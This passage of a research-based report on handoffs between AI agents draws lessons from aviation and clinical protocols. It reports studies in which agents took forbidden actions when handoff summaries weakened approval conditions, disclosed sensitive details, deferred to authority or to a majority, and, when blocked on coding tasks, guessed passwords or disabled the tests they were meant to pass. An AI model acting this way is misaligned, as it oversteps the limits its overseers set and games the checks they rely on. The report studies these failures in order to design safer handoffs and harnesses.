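A condition can also stay in the handoff but stop having any effect. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to send a summary of a supplier's security controls to someone outside the company. A reviewing agent correctly finds that the security team hasn't approved this, but the handoff describes the approval as "a formality" that should not hold up the deadline. The next agent acknowledges that approval is missing and tries to send the summary anyway.

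Sun and colleagues tested this on invented office tasks such as exporting customer data, sharing restricted documents and changing audit logs. In each task, a missing approval or similar obstacle ruled out certain actions. A reviewer with the full record identified the obstacle, a second model call wrote the handoff, and an executor chose an action. The executor saw the handoff and the goal but not the policy behind them. The reviewer was right in all 1,296 runs of the main experiment, which covered six model configurations, so any later error came from the handoff or the executor.

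They counted a condition as weakened if the handoff turned it into a caveat, put it off, dropped it or left out what the executor needed to act on it. When the handoff carried the condition over directly, none were weakened and no executor chose a forbidden action. The other results came from a comparison of summaries with 48 runs each:

| Handoff | Condition weakened | Forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
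| Condition carried over directly | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Light summary | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary handoff | 100.0% | 54.2% |
| Compressed handoff | 100.0% | 83.3% |
| Aggressively compressed handoff | 100.0% | 79.2% |

The "ordinary" handoff passed through two simulated rounds of summarising. For the two most compressed handoffs, the writer was also told that everyone agreed on delivery, so the comparison can't separate the effects of length and pressure.

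Other kinds of pressure had similar effects in the main experiment. Among these, leaving the next agent to sort out the approval led to the most forbidden actions, in 60.8 per cent of runs, and weakened 76.7 per cent of conditions. Presenting an earlier exception as a precedent weakened 38.3 per cent of conditions and led to forbidden actions in 24.2 per cent of runs. Compressing a handoff over several rounds weakened 97.2 per cent of conditions. When the writer kept a fixed set of fields, that fell to 27.8 per cent and no executor chose a forbidden action. This is better evidence for using a form than the programming tasks offer, because these handoffs contained conditions that could be lost.

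### What each field contributes

Sun and colleagues then repaired damaged handoffs by restoring four fields: a stop status (the action must not go ahead), a prerequisite (what has to happen first), a responsible authority (who can resolve the matter) and a fallback (what the agent may do meanwhile). They tested the repair on 64 damaged handoffs, each given to executors in two ways. Restoring all four fields cut the rate of forbidden actions from 85.2 to 0.0 per cent and raised the share of executors that recognised the condition as binding from 6.2 to 99.2 per cent.

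They also restored one field at a time in one experiment and left one out at a time in another.

| Field | Forbidden actions with only this field restored | Forbidden actions with only this field left out | Condition recognised with only this field left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop status | 0.0% | 7.0% | 40.6% |
| Prerequisite | 73.4% | 0.0% | 90.6% |
| Responsible authority | 21.9% | 0.0% | 92.2% |
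| Fallback | 10.9% | 0.0% | 91.4% |

An explicit stop was enough by itself, but telling the executor only which approval was missing barely improved on the first experiment's rate of 81.2 per cent without any repair.

The omission test measured only the executor's first action, not whether the job was finished, so the other three fields may matter more than the results suggest. An agent that knows it must stop, but not who can approve the next step, may wait indefinitely or ask the wrong person. The test was also imperfect because a field that the researchers left out of the repair might still appear in the original text, and the repair named the forbidden action even without the stop status.

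Part of the effect comes from the executor's instructions, which told it to obey explicit blocks but not to let caveats stop it. When Sun and colleagues instead told it to check for authorisation, forbidden actions fell from 85.2 to 1.6 per cent with the same damaged handoffs. Supplying the result of a permission lookup brought them to zero. A harness that looks up approvals could have the same effect, but it would not repair the handoff, so another agent that used the handoff without the check would still be at risk of taking a forbidden action.

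All the tasks were synthetic, with fixed permissions and a short list of possible actions, and the researchers deliberately created pressures that would weaken conditions. The 100 per cent figure therefore does not estimate how often handoffs fail in normal use. Across the main experiment, GPT-5.4-mini never chose a forbidden action, while DeepSeek V4 Pro in its reasoning mode did so in 58.3 per cent of runs. The repair results are more useful than the failure rates, because an explicit stop adds only a few words and is unlikely to do harm.

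### Facts that lose their restrictions

Restrictions on who may learn a fact can disappear in the same way. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Without Rules*, wrote 36 scenarios in areas such as scheduling, personnel and medical administration. Each contained facts the next agent needed, along with sensitive details and limits on their use, such as "for the coordinator only". GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-R1-32B and Qwen3-32B wrote the handoffs. A judge model then scored each limit and each needed fact from 0 (absent from the handoff) to 1 (fully preserved).

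In handoffs of at most 25 words, the score for limits fell from 0.954 to 0.690 with GPT-5-mini, from 0.880 to 0.580 with DeepSeek and from 0.915 to 0.557 with Qwen. The score for needed facts stayed at 0.97 or above. To test whether models dropped the limits because they read them as commentary, Wang and colleagues relabelled the same text from "context" to "instructions", but the scores hardly changed.

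They also compared free text with a schema. On their own scenarios, without a word limit, the schema preserved limits better than free text with DeepSeek (0.834 against 0.781) but worse with GPT-5-mini (0.938 against 0.976) and Qwen (0.847 against 0.939). A simpler template with separate sections for facts and local context scored at least as well as free text with all three models.

The schema scored 0.73 on 493 records from another research group's privacy test, while free text scored 0.47. The schema handoffs were more than twice as long, which may explain some of the gain. But the sectioned template scored 0.79 and was only slightly longer than the free text, so a few clear sections may be a better starting point than an elaborate schema.

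Preserving a limit better in the handoff doesn't guarantee that the next agent will respect it. In another test, Wang and colleagues had agents write reports from each kind of handoff and counted how many revealed sensitive information. GPT-5-mini did so in 11 of 48 reports with a schema meant to protect privacy and in eight of 48 with free text, but DeepSeek did so in six with the schema and nine with free text.

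The wording of the limit had a much larger effect. The next table shows how many reports out of 48 revealed the sensitive detail when only this wording changed.

| Wording in the handoff | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-R1-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 44 | 38 | 35 |
| "Use discretion" | 35 | 24 | 18 |
| "Please consider not disclosing" the detail | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| The detail is confidential | 2 | 2 | 3 |
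| Do not disclose the detail | 2 | 2 | 1 |

These counts cover only exact phrases and known variants. A judge that also looked for paraphrases found more leaks, but leaks still fell most sharply between "use discretion" and the polite request that named the detail. A vague warning may reassure whoever writes the handoff without telling the next agent what to withhold.

Wang and colleagues also gave agents a list of who was allowed to see each fact. When people had prepared the list correctly, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek revealed nothing in 48 reports each. When the researchers reversed the meaning of the entries, the counts rose to 44 and 38, about the same as with no limit at all. In the test with corrupted lists, a correct list did no better than a clearly worded sentence. The list's advantage is that code can check and enforce it, but somebody still has to get the entries right.

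### One model continuing another's work

Developers often switch models in the middle of a job because a cheap one is struggling or an expensive one has finished the hard part. *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Nacson et al., 2026) tested both kinds of switch on 500 programming tasks. It paired Claude Haiku 4.5 with the stronger Claude Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol. The second model received the original task and the edited files, either alone, with the full history or with a summary.

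Each cell gives the share of tasks solved and the average cost per task. The results for a single model differ between the two directions because each comparison includes only tasks that lasted long enough for a switch.

| | Weaker to stronger, Claude | Weaker to stronger, GPT | Stronger to weaker, Claude | Stronger to weaker, GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model alone | 60.7%, $0.40 | 58.7%, $0.06 | 75.8%, $0.85 | 85.8%, $0.47 |
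| Second model alone | 79.2%, $0.72 | 83.7%, $0.47 | 54.6%, $0.41 | 63.6%, $0.05 |
| Full history | 69.2%, $1.61 | 67.5%, $0.36 | 65.6%, $0.51 | 81.0%, $0.41 |
| Summary by first model | 71.8%, $0.75 | 68.8%, $0.27 | 66.8%, $0.52 | 79.8%, $0.43 |
| Edited files only | 72.4%, $0.81 | 79.7%, $0.50 | 60.9%, $0.59 | 75.4%, $0.43 |

The full history helped a weaker model taking over from a stronger one, but hindered a stronger model taking over from a weaker one. When the stronger model took over, removing the history while keeping the files raised the solved rate by 3.1 points for Claude and 12.2 for GPT. When the weaker model took over, the same change lowered the rate by 4.7 and 5.6 points, respectively. All four differences were statistically significant. Ganz and colleagues suggest that a stronger model may get stuck on the weaker one's mistakes, whereas a weaker model can use the stronger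 one's reasoning as a guide. Telling Opus that another model had done the earlier work made only a small difference.

For the Claude models, it would have been better still to discard Haiku's work, including its files, and have Opus start over. This would have solved 79.2 per cent of tasks at $0.90 each, including the cost of Haiku's attempt. Continuing from the full history solved fewer tasks and cost $1.61 each, mainly because Opus had to process the long history at every step.

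Each task ran only once in each condition, and the costs depend on current prices. Every successor also received the complete task, as in KC and Budathoki's comparison. The comparison is a good reason to leave a weaker agent's reasoning out of a handoff, but not to leave out the conditions the user set.

### Where each statement came from

A handoff may contain a restriction or permission that nobody issued. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) compared agents' handoff summaries with a record of what the agents were allowed to do. With two open-weight models, AI readers confirmed an invented restriction in 1.2 and 2.4 per cent of summaries, and an invented permission in 0.1 and 1.3 per cent. The readers checked only summaries that a screening rule had flagged, so the true rates may be higher.

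Invented permissions are rare but can do damage. When Chu replaced the false approvals with neutral text and ran the successor again, unauthorised actions fell from 24 to 7 in 120 runs. In a later set of 48 runs, they fell from 17 to 11. Chu made the first comparison after seeing other results, so it needs repeating. If each requirement and approval came with a reference to the original message or database entry, the harness could look it up and reject invented approvals.

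Work on handovers between people offers another reason to record sources. In *Structured State Reconciliation for Human–AI Task Handover* (Bishop, Stull and colleagues, 2026), 13 students played a game in which they ran errands for five patients in a hospital-like building. After ten minutes, each wrote a report for whoever would continue. The reports were incomplete, and so was the software's log, which recorded the students' movements and deliveries but not their conversations.

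Bishop and colleagues built a system that split both sources into separate facts, marked where each came from, flagged contradictions and removed facts that later events had made outdated. GPT-4.1-mini then wrote a new report from the result. They estimated, in units based on the game's layout, how much searching each report would save a successor and how much searching its errors would cause.

The students' own reports saved a median of 159 units, and the combined reports saved 549. The median loss from errors was 136 units in the students' reports and 46 in the combined ones. When GPT-4.1-mini got the student's report and the log without the intermediate steps, the saving was similar, but the loss from errors was 180 units. Some of those errors came from the student, and others appeared in neither source.

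The advantage disappeared with a stronger model, GPT-5.6-terra. Given both sources directly, it wrote reports at least as useful as the full system's, with no more misinformation. A designer with a current model therefore has little reason to copy the whole system just to improve accuracy. Recording the sources still lets someone check a disputed statement, although the system didn't print them in its final reports. No successor used the reports, so we don't know how much they would have helped.

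About 35 per cent of the clauses in the students' reports were advice, such as warnings and suggestions about what to do first, but the scoring gave no credit for it. A form with fields only for facts would leave out this advice.

### SBAR and I-PASS fields for agents

The evidence for the clinical formats came from people trained to use them, so it doesn't automatically apply to agents. However, researchers have tested counterparts to some of the formats' fields with agents.

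| Clinical field | Counterpart for agents | Evidence with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Situation (SBAR); illness severity (I-PASS) | Stop status: what the successor must not do yet | Tested by Sun and colleagues, and effective by itself; ranking several jobs by urgency is untested |
| Background (SBAR); patient summary (I-PASS) | Work done, files changed, tests and their results | Tested by KC and Budathoki, and saves effort; Ganz and colleagues found that a weaker model's full history can hold back a stronger one |
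| Assessment (SBAR) | The first agent's view of what is wrong | Plausible, but not tested separately |
| Recommendation (SBAR); action list (I-PASS) | Next steps, and who does each | Plausible, but not tested separately |
| Situation awareness and contingency plans (I-PASS) | A fallback while a condition is unmet | Tested by Sun and colleagues, and effective; plans for other events are untested |
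| Synthesis by receiver (I-PASS) | The successor states its next actions and the open conditions before it starts | Plausible, but not tested in handoffs |

The analogy with medicine is imperfect in places. A doctor who hears "watcher" uses years of experience to decide how often to check on the patient, whereas a stop status only rules out particular actions. An assessment could also do harm by passing on a weak agent's wrong theory, so it should be separate from the facts and easy to ignore.

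A handoff between agents needs several items that the clinical formats have no heading for. An incoming doctor's job and licence largely settle what they may do, and the patient's record normally shows who ordered each drug. But an agent's permissions can change from one task to the next. The handoff should therefore state what the successor may do, who may see each sensitive fact, what must happen before a blocked action can go ahead, and who can approve it. It should also give the source of each requirement and include the user's original request in full.

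The repair that worked for Sun and colleagues included the prerequisite and the authority, and the audience lists worked for Wang and colleagues when the lists were correct. No experiment has compared handoffs with and without sources, so the case for giving them rests on Chu's results and common sense. Permissions should stay in the harness, so that an invented sentence in a handoff can't grant one.

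### A half-finished refund job

Suppose the orchestrator at the online shop has noticed the wholesale orders and begun to pay the other refunds. Of the 214 double charges, 31 belong to wholesale customers. Another 12 are above €200 and need approval from the finance lead. The orchestrator has paid 120 of the remaining 171 when its context window fills up, and it writes this summary for its successor:

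> Refunds for the 13 October double charges are going well. We found 214 and have paid 120, and the rest are ready to go. Finance approval is pending for a few of the larger ones and should come through today. Wholesale customers have their own refund process.

Everything in this summary is correct except the claim that the rest are ready, yet a successor could reasonably pay all 94 remaining refunds. The summary makes the approval sound as if it is about to happen anyway, and it doesn't name the threshold or the finance lead. The remark about wholesale customers omits the instruction to leave their orders alone. The summary also doesn't identify the 120 refunds that have gone out, so the successor might pay some of them twice.

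A better handoff could look like this:

| Field | Content | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Do not pay the 12 refunds above €200. Do not touch the 31 wholesale orders. | Shop's refund rules; manager's third message |
| Required first | An approval for each of the 12 refunds in the finance database. None exists yet. | Finance database, checked at 14:05 |
| Who can approve | The finance lead | Shop's refund rules |
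| Until then | Leave the 12 unpaid, ask the finance lead about them and carry on with the other 51. | Orchestrator's suggestion |
| Done | 120 refunds paid. Check each order in the payments database before paying it. | Payments database |
| Next | Pay the 51 remaining refunds of €200 or less, then report to the manager. | Orchestrator's plan |
| Permissions | May read orders and pay refunds of €200 or less. May not contact customers. | Harness settings |
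| Not yet clear | Two refunds of €150 go to the same customer. Ask the manager whether finance should see them together. | Orchestrator's observation |
| Original request | The manager's messages, in full | Conversation log |

The exclusion of wholesale orders has no approval step because the manager ruled those orders out of this job. If the form had listed the exclusion as another condition to resolve, the successor might have asked the finance lead to approve refunds that nobody wanted it to make.

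Code can fill in much of this table by counting the paid refunds, looking up approvals and copying the manager's messages. The model then only has to write the suggestions and the open question. The harness should check the finance database again before each large payment, because the entry from 14:05 will soon be out of date.

### When to pass on the whole history

Passing on the whole history is better than using any form if the history fits comfortably in the successor's context window and the successor is allowed to see all of it and isn't much stronger than the first agent. The whole history is especially useful when nobody can predict which details will matter, as in an investigation or a long conversation where the user keeps changing the request.

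In KC and Budathoki's tests, all three successors had their highest solved rate when they received the full history. Two of them also used fewer tokens over the whole job than with either kind of note, because they spent fewer steps finding things out. When Ganz and colleagues switched from a stronger model to a weaker one, passing on the full history cost slightly less than passing on a summary in both model families.

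Even a stronger successor can benefit from a history made up mainly of findings. On difficult web research questions, GPT-5.6 Sol closed almost all of the quality gap between the two models after taking over Luna's full search history. This handoff still cost more than letting Sol start again. When a weaker agent has already muddled a programming task, it is usually better to start fresh or hand over just the edited files and the binding conditions.

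Privacy can also rule out passing on the full history. Wang and colleagues gave a single agent the complete transcript, including clear limits on what it could reveal. GPT-5-mini disclosed sensitive details in 20 of 48 reports and DeepSeek in 11. When they instead received a handoff that stated the limit clearly, GPT-5-mini did so in two and DeepSeek in one. A stronger model given the raw transcript disclosed sensitive details in only one of 48 reports. Still, if the successor doesn't need a sensitive detail, leaving it out is safer than relying on any model to withhold it.

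## What depends on trained people, and what could take its place in agents

The handoff form for the refund job has a field for anything "not yet clear", but the field helps only if the agent notices a problem.

Protocols for pilots and clinicians rely on similar skills. People have to notice when something is odd, ask when they are unsure and challenge a superior who seems to be wrong. They also have to follow the protocol under pressure and depart from it when it doesn't fit the situation. Airlines and hospitals spend years teaching these skills, so a designer who copies only the written protocol has to find a substitute for the teaching.

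### How people learn these skills

In December 1978 a United Airlines DC-8 circled near Portland, Oregon, while its captain dealt with a landing gear problem. It ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people. The other two crew members had mentioned the fuel, but not forcefully enough to make the captain land. The KLM flight engineer at Tenerife had likewise asked his question twice and then let it drop. NASA held a workshop on such accidents in 1979, and in 1981 United began teaching what became known as crew resource management (CRM). CRM teaches captains to invite doubts and everyone else to voice them more and more directly until the captain responds.

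Crews practise these skills in simulators, where an instructor can stage a fault during an ordinary flight and then discuss the crew's conversation with them. Many hospitals teach a similar series of increasingly strong phrases, from "I'm concerned" to "this is a safety issue". Trainee controllers then handle live traffic beside an instructor who can take over the frequency, and junior doctors work under senior ones for years. Licences and regular checks are meant to catch people whose skills have slipped.

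Aviation also tests the language skills of pilots and controllers. ICAO's *Manual on the Implementation of ICAO Language Proficiency Requirements* (2010) traces the requirements to a 1998 resolution, which followed several accidents and incidents in which their language played a part. ICAO adopted the requirements in 2003. Examiners rate pronunciation, structure, vocabulary, fluency, comprehension and interaction on a scale from 1 to 6. Pilots and controllers on international routes need at least level 4, and must retake the test periodically unless they reach level 6. The tests focus on plain language, which is needed when no standard phrase covers the situation.

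Software such as AutoCLC, a system from 2026, has begun to help assess closed-loop communication in training, but a team can complete every loop even when the instruction is wrong.

### How well the training works

The evidence that CRM training changes behaviour is fairly good. O'Connor and colleagues (2008) combined 16 evaluations and found large effects on attitudes and behaviour, and a medium effect on knowledge. But Helmreich, Merritt and Wilhelm (1999) pointed out that airline accidents are too rare, and courses too varied, for accident rates to show whether the training prevents accidents. They also reported that improvements in attitudes fade over time and that a small group of pilots rejects the training.

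Deaths are more common in surgery, which makes the effect of training on them easier to measure. Neily and colleagues (2010) compared 74 American veterans' hospitals that had introduced CRM-based team training with 34 that had not yet introduced it. Deaths after surgery fell by 18 per cent in the trained hospitals and by 7 per cent in the others. But the hospitals were not assigned at random, and the trained ones started with a slightly higher death rate, which left more room to improve. The programme also introduced briefings and checklists, so, as in the I-PASS studies, the effect of the training cannot be separated from that of the format.

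The case for language testing is weaker. Alderson (2010) surveyed the organisations that offered aviation English tests and found little reason for confidence in several of the tests. A licence may therefore certify a level of English that its holder doesn't have.

### Noticing that something is odd

Current models are good at noticing a false statement if they have a record to check it against. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, had eight models act as judges in real US Supreme Court cases. In each case they altered one lawyer's argument so that it misstated a procedural fact, such as how the lower court had ruled, but left the correct version in the case files. The models repeated the error as fact in only 2.9 per cent of their rulings.

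Agents did worse when they had to judge the quality of what others told them. In another test, they decided whether a conference should accept a scientific paper. Three vague reviews opposed the conference's real decision and one specific review supported it. The agents agreed with the vague majority in 48 per cent of cases. Much of that disagreement with the real decision was present even when they saw no reviews, and the reviews added about 17 percentage points.

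A prompt that spelled out the role's duties, such as deciding independently, lowered the figure to 28 per cent and removed the added effect. It also reduced how often agents followed a majority whose reviews were specific, from 99 to 91 per cent, so some of the improvement was general scepticism. A second layer of review contributed very little. The agent that made the final decision agreed with the recommending agent in 933 of 944 cases, and in 891 of 939 when its prompt told it to overrule recommendations based only on counting votes.

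For the refund job, this suggests giving the subagent the record instead of telling it to be alert. Code can also compare a message with the database, or flag any batch that includes a type of customer the request doesn't mention. An experienced finance clerk might have stopped at the word "wholesale" without such a rule.

### Asking when unsure

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents ask. It used 48 tasks, such as setting the permissions on a shared folder, each written in seven versions. One version was complete, and in each of the other six, the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. Five models ran every version three times in each of four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs.

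| Request | Agent asked for clarification | Task completed | Constraints respected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | – | 77.0% | 98.7% |
| Goal ambiguous | 13.2% | 25.9% | 94.3% |
| Goal missing | 31.8% | 13.8% | 92.5% |
| Context ambiguous | 11.7% | 30.4% | 91.7% |
| Context missing | 15.6% | 21.0% | 91.9% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 5.8% | 72.3% | 46.6% |
| Constraints missing | 4.9% | 77.5% | 4.7% |

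An agent that doesn't know the goal soon gets stuck and sometimes asks, but one that doesn't know the constraints can finish the job without anything prompting it to stop. The agents had no way of knowing rules that the request left out, so the 4.7 per cent in the last row isn't a sign of disobedience. The row for ambiguous constraints is more worrying, because the request mentioned restrictions but left their scope open, and agents mostly chose a reading and carried on.

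How often agents asked questions depended heavily on the harness. With the same five models, agents asked in 26.6 per cent of runs in one harness and in 8.5 to 10.7 per cent in the other three, averaged over the six incomplete versions. A designer can therefore raise the rate without changing the model. But questions help only where agents ask them. Huang, Li and colleagues estimated that full answers to the questions agents did ask would raise success by 24.1 points when the goal was missing, but by only about 3 points when the constraints were unclear or missing.

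An agent may also ask fewer questions because of its place in a team. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o ambiguous travel and trading requests. The model asked what the user meant when it worked alone, but never when it was the first agent in a pipeline. In one case, it chose one of the places named Springfield without asking which the user meant. There were only three runs per condition and GPT-4o is an old model, but the comparison is a reason to test agents in the positions they will occupy.

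Agents can also fail to ask for help when they have enough evidence that they are stuck. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, gave coding agents repair tasks and then blocked the repairs, for example by making the source folder read-only. When only outside help could solve the problem, agents collected enough evidence to establish this in 98.6 per cent of runs, typically within about eight steps. In a third of the runs they still continued until they reached the 80-step limit. Some guessed passwords or disabled the tests they were supposed to pass.

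Adding a tool called `escalate_to_human` cut the share of runs that reached a limit from 34.0 to 6.7 per cent, and the share with unsafe requests after the evidence was available from 3.89 to 0.68 per cent. The tool lets the model treat an unfinished task as an acceptable outcome, much as Kaiser's "I need you now" let a midwife call a doctor without first justifying the call. One model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, rarely used the tool, so Chen and colleagues had the harness detect the evidence and prompt the agent to review the remaining work. After they removed the obstacle, the share of tasks solved rose from 7.6 to 21.8 per cent.

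The requests for help nearly always named the obstacle, but 35.7 per cent only partly described the agent's progress and what it had checked. A form with required fields for these details could help. To catch unclear constraints, the form could also have a field for each constraint, and the harness could block the first payment until every one has a value from the user's request or a person's answer. This check would apply to every field, regardless of how uncertain the agent was.

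### Challenging a superior

In several experiments, agents gave way to each other even though they have no careers to protect. Huang, Jiang and colleagues passed a medical case through five agents in turn. The second applied the clinical guidelines and reached the right plan. The third, which was prompted to act as a biased senior clinician, recommended a wrong one. An auditor and a summariser then completed the case. When their prompts didn't mention the third agent's standing, the final plan was right in all ten runs. When their prompts described that agent as highly experienced, the final plan was wrong in all ten, even though those prompts also included a warning that authorities can be mistaken.

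Ten runs of one design can't give a general rate, but other work points the same way. Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, gave three small models medical questions with hints towards a wrong answer. The models deferred more to hints attributed to more expert sources, although no prompt had told them to rank the sources. Step-by-step reasoning only partly undid the effect.

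Agreement among peers can influence a model more than a peer's rank does. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) asked four small open models a question, showed them the answers of six simulated peers and asked again. The models gave up a correct answer 15.6 per cent of the time when the peers were divided, and 62.9 per cent of the time when all six agreed on the same wrong answer. Unanimous correct peers helped less, raising the rate at which models fixed a wrong answer from 32.7 to 51.5 per cent. Labelling one peer as a team leader or research director had a smaller effect than agreement among the peers.

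The peers gave no reasons, and newer models may resist better. Still, the four models differed widely. When all the peers were wrong, Gemma-2-9B gave up a correct answer 18.4 per cent of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 95.5 per cent. A designer can run a test like this before choosing a model, whereas an airline can't easily learn how a new copilot will behave when the captain is wrong.

*Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) found that telling agents to speak up made them voice disagreement more often, but that this wasn't enough if the other agents didn't reconsider their answers. Reasoning models often stated their dissent and also took on the majority's answer.

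CRM trains captains to draw out a hesitant colleague, and *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) tests models on the same skill. In one case, based on an investigation into the loss of a cargo ship, the model plays the chief mate. The third mate has seen a new hurricane warning, but the captain once told him to stop panicking about the weather, so he hints and holds back the numbers. In another case, a colleague who knows that a restaurant is unsafe goes quiet after a public correction, and shares what they know only if the model makes it safe to speak. Claude Opus 5.5 failed the restaurant case. One failure is weak evidence about the model, but few other tests measure this skill.

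Designers also have options that hospitals lack. A nurse will always know which doctor is the consultant, but a harness can strip job titles and vote counts from messages between agents, leaving only the reasons. It can also let any agent halt an action until code or a person has checked the disputed fact. In the refund job, the orchestrator shouldn't be able to overrule such a halt just by repeating its instruction. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) found that safety goals for the whole system could slip when each agent stayed within its own part. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety and give the team a written safety specification.

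### Keeping to the form and leaving it

Models are software, but they don't always follow a form. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) sorts failures that users reported. In 13.0 per cent of the reports, an agent broke an explicit instruction, and in 11.5 per cent it departed from the expected course, such as an agreed plan. These failures are common complaints, but the figures don't measure how often they happen, because people write about agents that annoy them.

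*ATC* (Maliha, Pramanik and Jha, 2026) compared several ways of keeping agents to their roles. The table gives results for teams of twelve agents from at least five model families on simulated office workflows.

| Method | Turns that fitted the agent's role | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Role described in the prompt | 67.4% | 59.2% |
| Role field in every message | 72.6% | 62.9% |
| Fixed order of work | 78.2% | 66.8% |
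| Check on each message, with a rewrite if it fails | 93.5% | 76.4% |

The check happens before a message reaches the other agents, so it also works with models whose internals the designer can't see. The figures in the middle column may overstate the check's benefit, because the checker corrects messages for much the same thing that the evaluation scores. The rise in completed tasks is better evidence. The role field helped less here than it did in the echoing study.

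Harnesses can also remove the means to break a rule. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of the source code of coding agents, describes how OpenCode stops its planning agent from using file-editing tools in most locations. But the agent can still use the command line, which can also change files, so the restriction doesn't block every way of editing them.

Keeping to an instruction is wrong when circumstances have changed. Huang, Jiang and colleagues told a team of trading agents to "never sell under any circumstances", but made protecting the client's money the more important goal. In four of six runs, the team held the shares through every round of bad news, when a good broker would at least have phoned the client.

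However, a designer wants this rigidity when a condition is binding. An agent that can decide for itself that the €200 limit no longer makes sense will sooner or later pay out a refund that nobody approved. Aviation lets a captain depart from the rules in an emergency because the captain is trained, is on the spot and has to answer for the decision afterwards. An agent may be on the spot, but it lacks that training and doesn't have to answer for its decisions. It is safer to let the agent depart from the form only by stopping to ask a person, and not to let it lift a condition itself.

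### Shorthand between partners

People who work together also develop shorthand. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) compared 45 pairs of GPT-5 agents with recordings of 42 human pairs in a game where one player describes an abstract shape and the other has to find it among 20. A human might describe an orange dinosaur-like figure at length at first and later say only "the dinosaur". Late in a session, people used about 30 per cent as many content words per round as at the start, while the agents still used about 90 per cent.

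The agents succeeded anyway, in 95.0 per cent of rounds compared with 99.8 per cent for people. To test whether partners influenced each other's wording, Wang and colleagues created artificial pairs by matching rounds from different pairs that described the same shape. Human wording overlapped far more between real partners than between artificial ones. For agents, the overlap was about 98 per cent in both cases. They described everything at length in similar words, without adapting to a particular partner.

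The agents' errors were concentrated in the later rounds, so they seem not to have learned from the shared history as people do. The comparison has weaknesses. All the agent pairs saw pictures from a single human session, a pair's session ended as soon as one agent revealed a label, and nothing rewarded brevity.

For handoffs, though, the lack of shorthand is partly an advantage. Standard phraseology exists partly because experienced people abbreviate. A new agent taking over from one of these GPT-5 agents could at least understand its descriptions without having been present for the earlier work. But the messages are longer, and the designer shouldn't assume that two agents will work together better after a thousand jobs than after one.

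### What each substitute can guarantee

| Substitute for training people | What it guarantees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The instruction is in the model's input | Whether the model acts on it |
| Further training of the model | Nothing in a single case, though it can change how often the model behaves well | Rare situations, and side effects on other behaviour |
| Schema | Every message has the required fields, with permitted values | Whether the values are true |
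| Harness rule | A blocked action doesn't happen, or a required message gets sent | Cases the rule doesn't cover, and whether the message reflects understanding |

A harness can block the refund job until the subagent has sent a readback, and can require the readback to include figures from the database so that copying the instruction isn't enough. But it can't make the agent understand why the manager wanted the wholesale orders left alone.

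Further training is the closest equivalent to CRM, because it can affect situations that nobody listed in advance. But it can also cause the problems it is meant to fix. Chen and colleagues attribute their agents' persistence to training that rewards finished tasks, and Joswin and colleagues trace deference to authority back to training. A team that trains a model to ask more questions has to check that it doesn't start asking about everything. Most teams that build on a commercial model have limited control over its training, so they choose a model, write prompts and build into the harness whatever must never fail.

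### Which human limits agents share

The strongest argument for relying on agents is that they lack some of the weaknesses that much of the human training exists to overcome, though they share others. An agent whose only job is to check readbacks isn't distracted by the next aircraft, as a controller can be, and doesn't get tired at four in the morning.

| Human limit | Practice that allows for it | Do agents share it? |
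|---|---|---|
| Mishearing | Numbers spoken digit by digit; verbatim readback | No, if they exchange text |
| Remembering only a few items at once | Short clearances | Not at that scale, but they lose conditions when they summarise long histories |
| Fatigue and competing tasks | Limits on working hours; a second person who checks | No fatigue; a separate checking agent can have a single task |
| Abbreviating with familiar partners | Standard phraseology | Not in the GPT-5 pairs |
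| Deferring to rank or to a majority | CRM; the recommendation in SBAR | Yes, to a degree that varies greatly between models |
| Carrying on with a task that should stop | Rules for breaking off a landing | Yes, unless the harness gives them an easy way to stop |

Agents are also much quicker to change than people. ICAO's members called for better English in 1998, the rules followed in 2003, and countries had until 2008 to meet them, or 2011 if they weren't ready. An online shop can add a rule to its harness and apply it to every agent the same afternoon. A mistake in the rule would also affect every agent, whereas a bad habit in one cockpit may never spread beyond a few crews.

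## Judging whether a protocol is followed and whether it helps

A change to the harness reaches every agent at once, so the online shop needs to find out early whether a new readback or handoff form works. It must measure separately whether agents use the form, whether the exchange conveys the message accurately, and whether harm decreases.

| Measurement | On the radio | On the ward | In the refund job |
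|---|---|---|---|
| Is the form used? | Share of clearances that pilots read back | Share of handoffs with all five I-PASS parts | Share of handoffs with the stop field filled in |
| Does the message survive? | The pilot has the altitude the controller meant | The day doctor knows about the scan at nine | The successor knows that wholesale orders are off limits |
| Does harm fall? | Fewer aircraft come too close to each other | Fewer patients suffer preventable harm | Fewer customers get a wrong refund |

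A protocol can do well on one measure and badly on another. In the study by Stenquist and colleagues, surgeons were still following I-PASS after 18 months, but readmissions had not fallen significantly. When Sun and colleagues told agents to check for authorisation before acting, forbidden actions almost stopped, yet 95.3 per cent of the handoffs were still damaged. The most damaged messages do not always cause the most harm, either. Repeated compression weakened more conditions than leaving the approval to the next agent did, but led to only about half as many forbidden actions.

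A protocol can also reduce harm by stopping work altogether. Chen and colleagues compared JSON handoffs with signed manifests. In one test, a relay rewrote a requirement on its way to the other agents. None of the 48 runs with signed manifests ended in either a bad decision or a correct one, because the system detected the change and refused to continue.

### What a compliance audit measures

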